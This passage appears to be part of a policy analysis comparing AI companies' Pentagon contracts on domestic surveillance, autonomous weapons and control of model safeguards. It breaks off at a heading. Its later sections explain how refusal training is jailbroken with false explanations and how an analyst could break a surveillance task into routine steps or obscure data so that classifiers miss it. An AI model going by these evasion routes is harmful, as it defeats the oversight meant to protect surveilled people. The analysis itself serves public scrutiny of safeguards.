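The word "identifiable" helps for a similar reason. Location data tied to an advertising ID has no name attached, but it is identifiable if an analyst can link it to a person. ICE's argument about advertising IDs should therefore fail under this clause.

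The second sentence is oddly worded too, because it states what "the Department understands" the first sentence to prohibit rather than prohibiting anything itself. A hostile lawyer could argue that an understanding is weaker than a promise, and that the opening phrase, "Consistent with applicable laws", limits the whole ban to what is already illegal. EFF expects the government to make the second argument, because the government has rarely accepted that following the law rules out surveillance of Americans. OpenAI has a good reply, though. The Pentagon agreed to an interpretation that expressly includes purchased data, and it believes that buying such data is legal. If the ban covered only illegal conduct, the reference to purchased data would have almost no effect.

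So the addition probably prohibits some lawful surveillance, which the February text did not clearly do. How much is uncertain, and other parts of the contract may change the answer. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, told The Intercept, "There is nothing OpenAI can do to clarify this except release the contract." He thought OpenAI might have known its red lines were "fake", or might have understood the contract differently from the Pentagon. Mulligan told one user on X that she was not obliged to share the contract's language. OpenAI's position has not changed since. In September, its spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects the company's ban on mass domestic surveillance.

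### The exclusion of the NSA

Along with the new sentences, OpenAI announced that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services. The NSA intercepts communications and ran many of the surveillance programs that worry critics. Laperruque says the restriction also covers the Defense Intelligence Agency and calls it meaningful.

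It is unclear whether the exclusion is part of the contract. OpenAI published the two surveillance sentences as contract language but described the exclusion only in its own words. OpenAI says on its website that serving these agencies would require "a new agreement", while Altman wrote on X that it would require "a follow-on modification to our contract". Carson told The Intercept that he did not believe the provision was in the contract, partly because it would keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent intelligence work on the war with Iran. Rozenshtein thought such a restriction would belong in the contract, not in a tweet. In a September statement, Evans listed OpenAI's three red lines but did not mention intelligence agencies.

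Even if the exclusion is binding, it applies to organizations, not activities. Special Operations Command, which bought the prayer-app data, is a combatant command, not an intelligence agency, so it could presumably use OpenAI's models. Laperruque asks whether intelligence staff serving in a joint task force would have access, and whether an excluded agency could ask another part of the Pentagon to run a task for it. OpenAI has not publicly answered either question.

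The exclusion does not cover U.S. Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, despite its close ties to the NSA. Paul Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board, once led both organizations at the same time. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency* found that OpenAI had an active $3.5 million contract to provide "AI platform training" to Cyber Command when it announced the exclusion. The contract does not contradict OpenAI's statement, because Cyber Command is not an intelligence agency and the work was training.

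The exclusion may not last either. Mulligan wrote in March that she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place". In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The NSA was then taking a key role in a voluntary government program for testing models. Testing a model is different from using it to analyze intelligence, so the remark does not show that the exclusion has ended.

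### Google and xAI

Google has published no contract language on surveillance. Its stated commitment to a consensus against domestic mass surveillance is only an intention, which a company can sincerely hold while signing a contract that gives it no way to object. The statement also leaves open whether analyzing lawfully purchased data counts as mass surveillance, the question that divides Anthropic from the Pentagon.

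There is no statement of that kind for xAI. In a letter of 6 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Hegseth for the full terms of all eight agreements announced on 1 May and whether they allow "incidental, non-targeted surveillance" (Warren, 2026). She also asked whether OpenAI's terms were still those of 28 February and how the May agreements differed from xAI's February agreement. By her account, the Pentagon had disclosed nothing about the contracts' substance except that they allow "lawful operational use".

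### One request under each company's terms

Suppose a combatant command buys phone-location records from a broker. Most of the phones belong to people abroad, but about a million belong to Americans. An analyst asks a model to link the records with other purchased data and work out where each owner lives and works and whom they meet. The government's lawyers consider the purchase lawful, and no court has ruled otherwise.

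The answer depends partly on what the analyst is looking for. The table lists separately a request aimed at the Americans in a set of data and one aimed at the foreigners in the same data. It also includes a later search for one American whose name comes up.

| Terms | Profile the Americans | Find foreigners, with Americans in the data | Then trace one American |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 28 February | Unclear | Probably permitted | Unclear |
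| OpenAI, with the 2 March addition | Forbidden | Unclear, probably permitted | Forbidden on a plain reading |
| Google | Unclear; no published ban | Probably permitted | Probably permitted |
| xAI | Permitted if lawful, as far as is known | Permitted if lawful, as far as is known | Permitted if lawful, as far as is known |
| Anthropic's rejected exception | Forbidden | Unclear | Probably permitted if lawful |

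Under OpenAI's February text, the analyst would first argue that purchased records are not "private information". If that failed, a foreign-intelligence purpose would probably justify the search for foreigners, and the command's internal rules would make the monitoring "constrained". Profiling the Americans for its own sake would be harder to justify, because it would have no foreign-intelligence purpose.

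The March addition changes the result most clearly for the first request, because profiling a million Americans from purchased data is deliberate and uses the kind of information the clause names. Its effect on the search for foreigners is less clear. The analyst knows that the model will build profiles of Americans along the way, but can call this incidental. Tracing one of those Americans afterwards looks like deliberate tracking in the ordinary sense, although the government could still use its argument that searching stored data is not surveillance.

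Google publicly opposes "domestic mass surveillance", which would seem to include the first request because it covers a million people. But Google has not shown that its contract prohibits such surveillance. Nothing in the public record suggests that xAI could object to any of the three requests if the government considers them lawful.

Anthropic's exception would have forbidden the profiling of Americans even where the law allowed it. It would have offered less certain protection against the other two requests. Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence, and Anthropic's public statements do not specify how many Americans a foreign search can include before it becomes mass domestic surveillance. A search for one person is not mass surveillance, so in that case OpenAI's March wording appears to give more protection than Anthropic asked for.

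These answers would change if a court extended *Chatrie* to purchased data. The command would then need a warrant for the Americans' records. Without one, the request would be unlawful and fall outside every company's permission for lawful use, including xAI's.

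## The limits on autonomous weapons

OpenAI's contract cites Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and the contract's limits are hard to judge without knowing what the directive requires.

### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons mainly by who picks the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". Its software may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer the weapon to the target, but a person has to choose what it attacks. A homing missile fired at a particular aircraft is semi-autonomous, even though nobody steers it after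 launch.

A "specific target group" is something like one formation of enemy tanks. A whole class, such as every tank of a certain model, doesn't count, so a drone sent to destroy any such tank it finds would be autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives a harder hypothetical case, in which a drone swarm is launched at a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the swarm may search for them one by one.

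Autonomous weapons also include operator-supervised weapons, which choose and attack targets by themselves while a person watches and can stop them. Specialists describe that person as "on the loop". The person is "in the loop" with a semi-autonomous weapon and "out of the loop" with a fully autonomous one.

The same weapon can move between these categories. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drones can carry out an entire mission by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. If so, the military could make the drones autonomous by changing its own procedures.

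The directive requires weapons in every category to be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that calls it "a flexible term" whose meaning depends on the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within a weapon. A commander can also exercise human judgment without manually controlling a weapon, by studying the situation and deciding to launch one that then finds its own targets.

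A Senate committee has tried to make the standard more precise. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft defense bill that the committee finished on 10 June would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. It would also require records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The draft also largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

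US policy therefore does not ban autonomous weapons, which the Congressional Research Service notes is "contrary to a number of news reports". Warren pointed out in her July letter that no law bans them either, so Emil Michael was mistaken when he told CBS News that law and policy already barred them.

The policy does require testing and approval. The military must test a weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon can't complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must break off or ask for instructions. Generally, three senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before the military fields it. Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the officials who approve development.

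Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review, including purely semi-autonomous ones. Supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against fast or massed attacks are also exempt if they fire at equipment and not at people. This exemption is very close to Michael's example of a drone swarm approaching a base. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for "urgent military need", but a recent law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver.

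There is little public evidence of how well the review works. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that it had not yet applied to any weapon. The Pentagon has since disclosed little about which weapons go through it, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The rules may also change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days.

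### OpenAI's clause and its public red line

OpenAI's contract says that the Pentagon will not use its system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This clause does not restrict that use when no such rule applies.

Few rules require human control. The directive's general standard is human judgment, which the Congressional Research Service distinguishes from control. Read literally, OpenAI's ban would therefore not apply to an autonomous weapon that the Pentagon had properly reviewed and approved. A court might read "human control" more loosely, to mean whatever human role the directive requires, but the clause would then only repeat the Pentagon's own policy.

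The clause has one fairly clear use, which is to bar the Pentagon from letting OpenAI's model choose targets for a semi-autonomous weapon. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous only if an operator keeps control over the choice of targets, and the directive forbids commanders to use such a weapon autonomously without specific approval. Letting the model choose them would break both the Pentagon's policy and the contract. But the Pentagon could approve the weapon as autonomous, and nothing OpenAI has published gives the company a part in that decision.

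The word "independently" narrows the ban further. The ban seems not to cover a model that recommends an attack if a person makes the final decision, and the published sentences do not specify how much thought that person must give the decision.

The same clause bars the model from taking over "other high-stakes decisions", but again only if existing rules already require a person to approve them. The contract then calls for "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. This restates the directive, though it may let OpenAI treat an untested deployment as a breach of contract. The requirement is also odd because it sets conditions for putting AI into autonomous weapons, while OpenAI presents the agreement as keeping its models out of them.

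Anthropic's limit would have kept Claude out of fully autonomous weapons even if the Pentagon had tested a weapon and every reviewer had approved it. The Pentagon could fairly reply that its tests exist to catch unreliable weapons, so if today's models are as unreliable as Amodei says, any weapon that relies on one should fail. That is a good argument for OpenAI's approach if the review is strict. But outsiders can't check how strict it is, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior approvals.

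Anthropic's limit is also narrower than the public argument sometimes suggested. Amodei objected only to weapons that take humans "out of the loop entirely", which leaves room for semi-autonomous weapons and probably for supervised ones. Michael's base defense would therefore probably have been acceptable, if a supervisor with no time to react still counts as in the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) noted in April that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. The dispute was therefore mostly about future uses.

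OpenAI's public red line, "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", is much broader than its contract. It omits the contract's word "independently" and applies regardless of what the law or Pentagon policy requires. It also omits Anthropic's word "fully", so under the directive's definitions it would cover supervised weapons too. OpenAI may not have meant to go that far, because elsewhere on the same page it says it shares Anthropic's two red lines and refers to "fully autonomous weapons".

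On either reading, the contract sentence falls short of the red line. OpenAI says the sentence is only one of several protections. Asked whether the Pentagon could use its models to power autonomous weapons, the company replied "No" and cited its safety stack, cloud-only deployment, the contract, and existing law and policy, with its own staff as additional assurance. Since the contract, the law and the directive all allow autonomous weapons in some cases, OpenAI's "No" depends heavily on the technical measures. OpenAI used the cloud-only argument to answer Anthropic directly.

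### Does cloud-only deployment rule out autonomous weapons?

OpenAI argued that its cloud deployment "would not permit powering fully autonomous weapons, as this would require edge deployment". In a cloud deployment, the model runs on central servers that users reach over a network, while edge deployment puts the model on the device that uses it, such as a drone. The contract sentences OpenAI published do not mention the cloud, but the company describes the cloud-only restriction as part of the agreement.

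The argument works best for a drone that has to fight while the enemy is jamming its radio link. A drone that has lost its link can't use a model on a distant server. According to Just Security, Russia has used such a drone, the V2U, whose onboard software can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without an operator. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, operators selected the final targets on their screens, but each drone could adjust its flight path after losing contact with its pilot. The Congressional Research Service describes the ability to fight without communications as the main military advantage of lethal autonomous weapons.

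If OpenAI keeps its models off devices, the Pentagon can't build one into a drone like the V2U. But before takeoff, an OpenAI model on a server could still pick the search area and write the target description that another company's software on the drone would follow. It is unclear whether OpenAI would call this directing an autonomous weapon.

The definition of an autonomous weapon also doesn't require it to work under jamming. Suppose a model on a server picks targets from satellite images and sends their coordinates straight to missile launchers, with no person approving the attacks. The missiles need no AI model on board, yet the servers and launchers together select and attack targets without an operator, which is what the directive means by autonomy. OpenAI's claim that full autonomy requires edge deployment therefore holds for weapons that must work without a network, but not for those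 with a reliable connection.

With a person back in that process, a model could rank 300 possible targets and an officer could approve the whole list in ten minutes, or two seconds per target. Cloud-only deployment would not prevent this, because a model can rank targets from a server.

The directive would probably treat this arrangement as semi-autonomous, if it applied at all. The directive lets software point out and prioritize targets as long as an operator controls the selection, and it sets no minimum time for the operator to decide. It also exempts autonomous systems that are not weapons, which may include a ranking program on a server. According to Just Security, AI in the Iran war already automates or advises on steps that come before anyone fires a weapon. Rules that focus on the weapon may not cover those steps.

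It is also hard to apply any of the companies' limits to bulk approval. OpenAI could say that its model was not acting independently, because an officer approved the list of targets. Anthropic's limit would not apply either, because a human is formally in the loop. Central Command's reported use of Claude to identify targets in Iran is consistent with this reading of Anthropic's limit.

At a hearing on 16 September, witnesses warned members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Cameron Stanley's sworn figure for Project Maven, 2,000 targets in 96 hours, works out to about one target struck every three minutes. This rate gives a sense of the pressure on the people who check a model's recommendations, but it doesn't show that anyone approved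 targets carelessly, because many officers may have shared the work.

A contract could address bulk approval by requiring an officer to examine the evidence for each target separately. The Senate draft's requirement to keep records of target selection would let investigators reconstruct what the model recommended and why. The sentences OpenAI has published contain neither safeguard.

### Google's and xAI's terms

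Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports that, under Google's contract, the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The wording comes from The Information's reporting. As quoted in Urwin (2026), *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*, Google's public statement of a "consensus" against such weapons omits the words "and control".

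If the reported wording is accurate, Google's clause improves on OpenAI's in two ways. It does not depend on another rule requiring human control, and it calls for "control" as well as oversight, which is arguably more than the directive's "judgment". But like the directive, it uses the weak word "appropriate", and the agreement reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. The Pentagon would therefore decide how much oversight is appropriate. The clause would also be weaker if the contract uses "should not", which may express only a shared intention, rather than "shall not".

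xAI has no public limit on weapons. The directive still applies to any weapon that uses Grok, because it governs the military's weapons regardless of who supplies the software. OpenAI's contract sentence may therefore add less protection beyond what already applies to xAI than it first appears, since Pentagon policy already prohibits most of what the sentence forbids. OpenAI's advantage is that it can treat a violation as a breach of contract and that it keeps its models off devices.

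The table compares the companies' terms for two systems: a drone that uses an onboard model to choose its own targets, and a server-based model that produces a ranked list of targets for a person to approve in bulk.

| Terms | Drone that chooses its own targets | Ranked targets approved in bulk |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract sentence | Forbidden only where existing rules require human control | Probably permitted |
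| OpenAI's public red line and cloud-only deployment | Ruled out for OpenAI's own models | Probably permitted |
| Google's reported wording | Depends on what counts as appropriate oversight and control | Depends on the same question; probably permitted |
| xAI | Permitted if lawful, as far as is known | Permitted if lawful, as far as is known |
| Anthropic's rejected exception | Forbidden if no human is in or on the loop | Probably permitted |

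### The drone-swarm challenge

A Pentagon competition early in 2026 gives some evidence of what the companies were willing to build. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the military, announced it on 13 January in *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), with up to $100 million in awards. The DIU and its partners, the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), wanted an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's spoken, written or touch commands into instructions for a fleet of autonomous vehicles. Companies had until 25 January to apply and would then compete in successive stages, dropping out if they failed one.

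Officials described the project differently. DAWG's director, Frank Donovan, said the human, "the ethical decision maker", must always understand what the system is doing and why. Michael Dodd, the Defense Innovation Unit's acting deputy director, said the software would "directly impact the lethality and effectiveness" of the vehicles. According to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, the later phases of the five-phase project include finding targets and eventually attacking them.

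Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI took part in the trial by partnering with two defense technology firms that the Pentagon had selected. The Decoder names one as Applied Intuition. Two of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that OpenAI's technology would only translate a commander's voice into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targeting.

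If that is right, the role is probably consistent with OpenAI's red line, because the commander chooses the target and other software flies the drones. But translating a command can require interpretation. If a commander says "take out the vehicles by the bridge", the software has to work out which vehicles and which bridge, and a mistake could send the drones to the wrong place. The Decoder reports that several defense officials told Bloomberg they were worried about generative AI in weapons, and stressed that the AI should translate commands and not control the drones' behavior. Their concern was close to Amodei's, although they worked for the other side of the dispute.

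SpaceX and xAI reportedly had a larger role. Bloomberg's sources said the two companies were among the few selected, and The Decoder reports they were working together across the entire project, which would include the phases on finding and attacking targets if they got that far. The evidence is weaker than for OpenAI's role, since the companies did not respond to questions from Reuters, which could not verify the report. Nothing is public about any conditions they attached to their work. Musk signed an open letter in 2015 warning about the dangers of autonomous weapons.

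Google also applied, and its proposal succeeded, but it told the government on 11 February that it was withdrawing. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites internal records showing that the decision followed an ethics review. According to Tom's Hardware, Google officially attributed the withdrawal to a lack of resources. Both reasons may be true, but the timing makes it likely that ethics played some part.

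The withdrawal shows that Google can still refuse to build something for the military, but it doesn't limit what the military does with Gemini. Google signed its classified agreement about ten weeks later. The reported terms wouldn't stop another contractor from using Gemini to translate commands for a drone swarm, as long as the Pentagon considered the human oversight appropriate.

Anthropic also applied to the drone swarm contest, during its dispute with the Pentagon, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). Earlier accounts had suggested that xAI was the only leading AI company to bid in its own right. Anthropic's bid is compatible with its red line if the company meant to help people command drones and not to let the drones choose their own targets. That distinction would have been harder to keep in the final phases, when the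 software moved on to finding and attacking targets.

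## Who controls the model's safeguards

OpenAI relies on its safety stack at least as much as on its contract for its confident "No" on surveillance and weapons. This software can block requests for uses that the contract can only prohibit. How well that works depends on what the software can recognize and who may change it.

### How a request passes through a safety stack

The innermost layer of a safety stack is the model's training. A company trains its model to refuse certain requests, and the model keeps this tendency even on a network with no connection to the company. For example, the consumer version of ChatGPT refused to help The Intercept prioritize targets for drone strikes.

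A model that refused every question about targets would be of little use to a military headquarters, so any supplier has to loosen its model's refusal training for some defense work. Users can also often get around this training by giving the model a false explanation for the request, which is one form of jailbreak.

The next layer consists of classifiers, separate programs that check the request before it reaches the model or the answer before it reaches the user. A classifier can block a forbidden request or flag it for later review. According to thezvi, the classifiers attached to Claude Gov, Anthropic's national security models, could do both. A company can update a classifier without retraining the model, and the classifier may catch a request that uses a false story to get past the model. But making a classifier stricter so that it misses less also blocks more legitimate work. A classifier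 that reads requests one at a time also can't detect a pattern across thousands of them.

People can notice such patterns if the system keeps records and they have access to them. The company's staff can review flagged requests on a public service, but reviewers on a classified network need security clearances and generally can't tell uncleared colleagues what they have read. Those colleagues may include the executives who must decide whether the customer has crossed a red line.

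None of these layers can reliably detect the purpose behind an ordinary-looking request. The analyst with a million Americans' phone locations bought from a broker could ask the model to find where each phone is at night, then match those places to addresses, then list the phones that are often in the same place. Each step is routine data work. Coordinates in Ohio would show that the phones were in the United States, but not who owned them, how the government got the records or whether the analyst was investigating a threat to a military base. The analyst could also hide the location by replacing the coordinates with code numbers.

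The same problem arises with weapons, because a model that ranks targets can't detect whether an officer will study the list or another program will act on it automatically.

A safety stack can be useful even if it misses some requests. Mass surveillance takes a very large number of requests, or very large files, so a reviewer who read even a small sample might discover it. The reviewer would have to be independent of the agency doing the surveillance. OpenAI has not disclosed whether its agreement lets it keep records of the military's requests.

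### What OpenAI says it controls

OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safety stack and will not give the Pentagon models that are "guardrails off" or lack safety training. It runs and can update the classifiers, which it says will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". Engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety and alignment researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI says it did not take on classified work earlier because its safeguards weren't ready.

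Altman went further at a staff meeting on 27 February, a few hours before he announced the deal. According to *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026), Altman told employees that if the model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply. He also said OpenAI would choose which models to deploy and where.

If the contract supports all this, OpenAI has considerable power. For example, it could add a classifier to detect bulk matching of phone locations to home addresses, even if the Pentagon's lawyers considered the work legal. This power would partly make up for the weak wording of OpenAI's February surveillance clause and contradict the theory that a lawful-use clause prevents a company from blocking lawful requests.

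But the contract sentences that OpenAI published don't include the phrase "full discretion" or any promise to accept the model's refusals. The blacked-out section on "System Oversight" might contain them. The details also seem to have been unsettled when OpenAI announced them. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* reports that Connie LaRossa, OpenAI's national security policy lead, said on 4 March that the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated". A three-month implementation period was supposed to settle open questions, including the technical safety mechanisms and how the military would deploy the models. OpenAI may already have had the right to decide these questions while they were open. It last updated its page about the agreement on 2 March, so the page doesn't cover how the talks ended.

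The promise to keep staff in the loop is also vague. OpenAI can't mean that its researchers approve each request, because there would be far too many. The researchers might read a sample of requests, examine only flagged ones or just receive reports about how the model performs. The engineers' role is clearer, because the contract document that The Intercept obtained describes them as helping government employees set up and use the system. An engineer in that job may notice misuse, but is mainly there to help the same employees who might be misusing the system.

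Other companies' software may further complicate OpenAI's control. In March, a person who knew OpenAI's plans said it was not working with Palantir on Pentagon projects, according to The Decoder. By September, however, Emil Michael was telling reporters that people using Project Maven, which runs on Palantir's software, had seen newer versions of ChatGPT and preferred them to Claude (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). It is unclear how OpenAI's safety stack works inside Maven. If Palantir's program writes the requests, OpenAI's classifiers may have even less information about what the user is trying to do.

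### Whether this protects better than a usage policy

OpenAI claimed its agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". It argued that other labs had reduced or removed their safety guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies, the written rules about what customers may do.

A usage policy can't stop anyone by itself, and a company that can't see how its customer uses the model has to trust the customer to follow the policy. Bloomberg News, for example, asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war. According to The Intercept, he said he did not know.

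However, OpenAI's claim may be wrong about Anthropic. Thezvi reports that Claude Gov came with classifiers and with Anthropic engineers who could monitor queries, but doesn't know whether the contract guaranteed this or the Pentagon simply allowed it.

The court record casts doubt on thezvi's claim that engineers monitored queries. In an April filing, Anthropic told the appeals court in Washington that it had no visibility into its models, no technical control over them and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The federal court in California also found that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's requests. That finding is better evidence than thezvi's blog post, which is based partly on private sources. The post may still be right about the classifier, since one installed alongside the model could block requests without reporting to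 Anthropic.

According to Axios, OpenAI lifted ChatGPT's ordinary safeguards for the military's unclassified systems. OpenAI later wrote that it had been, and remained, unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work. Both statements could be true if the safeguards it lifted were not the key ones, but OpenAI has not explained which safeguards it considers key.

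Amodei gave Anthropic's reply in an internal memo of about 1,600 words, which he sent to more than 2,000 employees and which soon leaked. He wrote that safeguards like OpenAI's were, for military uses, "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". According to The Decoder's summary, he argued that a model can't determine whether there is a human in the loop, whether the data concerns Americans or foreigners, or whether customers consented to share it. He also argued that refusals are unreliable and that a jailbreak can be "as easy as just misinforming the model about the data it is analyzing". Amodei also scorned a classifier that Palantir had offered to both companies. He thought Palantir saw the problem as unhappy employees whom Anthropic needed to placate.

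The percentages are only a guess, made in anger. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei apparently wrote the memo within hours of the announcement of OpenAI's deal, and he later apologized for it. His technical argument is much better. The phone-location example shows that a model can do every step of a surveillance project without being given any information that identifies it as surveillance. Amodei overstates the problem a little, because data often contains clues about its origin. The Pentagon could also label each dataset with its source and legal basis for a classifier to check, but this would work only if the Pentagon labeled the data honestly.

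Amodei's argument also applies to Anthropic. If software can't recognize forbidden surveillance, a company that can't see its customer's requests won't recognize it either, and a contractual ban will be very hard to enforce. The ban would still give officers and government lawyers a reason to refuse a project. Classifiers are better at stopping a careless user, or one acting without approval. Neither protects much against an agency determined to hide what it is doing, so the two work better together.

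By Amodei's account in the memo, the Pentagon also offered near the end of the talks to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". A safety stack would struggle to detect this kind of use, so software could not easily have replaced the protection lost by deleting the phrase.

### The control the Pentagon objected to

The government's case against Anthropic makes OpenAI's claims more surprising. In a March court filing, government lawyers called Anthropic an "unacceptable risk" because it could disable or alter its technology during a war to suit its own interests, according to Frenkel (2026). Anthropic answered that it could not manipulate Claude on the classified networks, Newsday reported. It also pointed out that the Pentagon could test each model before deploying it.

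OpenAI claims more control over its model's safeguards than Anthropic says it ever had. If OpenAI can update its classifiers whenever it likes, it can change what the system refuses after the Pentagon has tested it. A badly designed update during an operation could block legitimate requests, which is very close to the danger the government described in court.

There are two likely explanations. The unpublished terms may give the Pentagon some control over updates, in which case "full discretion" is an exaggeration. Or the Pentagon may trust OpenAI more. Thezvi, in *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, favors the second and argues that the contract terms hardly matter. In this account, OpenAI trusts the Pentagon not to do anything too illegal, and the Pentagon trusts OpenAI not to let its safeguards suddenly get in the way. If that is right, OpenAI may keep its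 discretion only as long as it rarely uses it against the Pentagon's wishes.

### Google's duty to adjust its filters

Google's agreement requires it to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, according to a Reuters story on the website of the radio station 97.9 WEVE. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* contrasts this with OpenAI's "full discretion" and calls Google's contract the more permissive of the two.

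Both outlets credit The Information for the detail. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, also wrote on X that Google "commits to modify safety filters at government request", according to Fortune (2026). Turner may have known the terms directly, since he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, or he may have been relying on the press report. Google has not published the clause.

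A duty to adjust filters can have a legitimate purpose. Filters designed for the public might block an army doctor's questions about blast injuries or an intelligence officer's request to translate a terrorist's threats. Every military supplier has to make changes like these, and OpenAI presumably makes them too. The important question is whether the company can refuse a change.

Suppose the Pentagon asked Google to switch off a filter that flagged attempts to match Americans' phone locations to their homes, because the filter kept interrupting an investigation. Google would apparently have to help, unless an unpublished term lets it object. Its contract would still contain the reported sentence against domestic mass surveillance, but Google would have lost its technical means of noticing a violation. OpenAI could refuse the same request, if its description of its contract is accurate.

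The duty may not require Google to retrain Gemini itself to refuse less, because "safety settings and filters" most naturally means the layers around the model. It is also unclear whether the duty covers every request or only reasonable ones.

### Military versions of the models

Several companies now supply special versions of their models to the military. Anthropic says it was the first to build custom models for national security customers. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work, opened in December 2025 with a special version of Gemini. It added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon intended the platform for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors.

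Calling a model a military version reveals little about its safeguards. The company may have retrained it to refuse less, given it different standing instructions or just moved it to more secure servers. Lopez notes in the Pentagon news story *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that the special version of Gemini is cleared for "Impact Level 5", a security grade for cloud services that hold sensitive but unclassified information. The grade concerns how well the system protects data, not which requests the model will carry out.

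Neither xAI nor the Pentagon has publicly explained what the military version of Grok refuses, whether classifiers check its answers or who can change its settings. This version, Grok for Government, comes from Starshield AI, another Musk business. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon launches Musk's Grok for military use* reports that it has Impact Level 5 accreditation and quotes the Pentagon's description of it as "engineered for secure, consistent enterprise use". The version on classified networks may be different again because, according to Vincent, suppliers and deployment methods vary between the Pentagon's systems.

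This matters more for Grok than for the other models because an earlier government finding said it tended toward unsafe compliance in "unguarded configurations", which implies that its behavior depends heavily on the controls around it. A version with strict instructions and good classifiers might be acceptable, but outsiders can't tell whether the military has one. In March, Senator Warren's office (2026) wrote that it was unclear what documentation xAI had given the Pentagon about its safety controls, or whether the Pentagon had evaluated it. In her letter to Hegseth, Warren also cited hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations that turned up on Google. That leak is a reason to worry about how xAI handles data, but it isn't direct evidence about the military version.

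Michael's public praise of Grok was about its performance. He said Maven users found it "way faster" than ChatGPT and Claude, which doesn't show whether its safeguards are weaker.

One official complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil offers no API and doesn't let users build agents, limits that probably have nothing to do with safety policy. The official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home could accomplish what took four hours on government systems. But these limits also make mass surveillance harder, because it would require typing huge numbers of requests by hand. Google's classified agreement includes API access, so the most sensitive work lacks this unintended safeguard.

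The table compares what is publicly known about control of each company's safeguards.

| Company | Who decides on changes | What the company can see of military requests | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI, with "full discretion" | Unclear; it says cleared researchers are "in the loop" | OpenAI's own description; absent from the published contract sentences |
| Google | Google must reportedly help make changes the government requests | Unknown | The Information, as relayed by Axios and Reuters; Turner's post |
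| xAI | Unknown | Unknown | No published terms |
| Anthropic, before the dispute | Unclear; it says it could not alter a deployed model | Nothing, according to the California court; thezvi reports that its engineers could monitor queries | Court findings and filings; a blog post based partly on private sources |

### The "minimal refusal rates" documents

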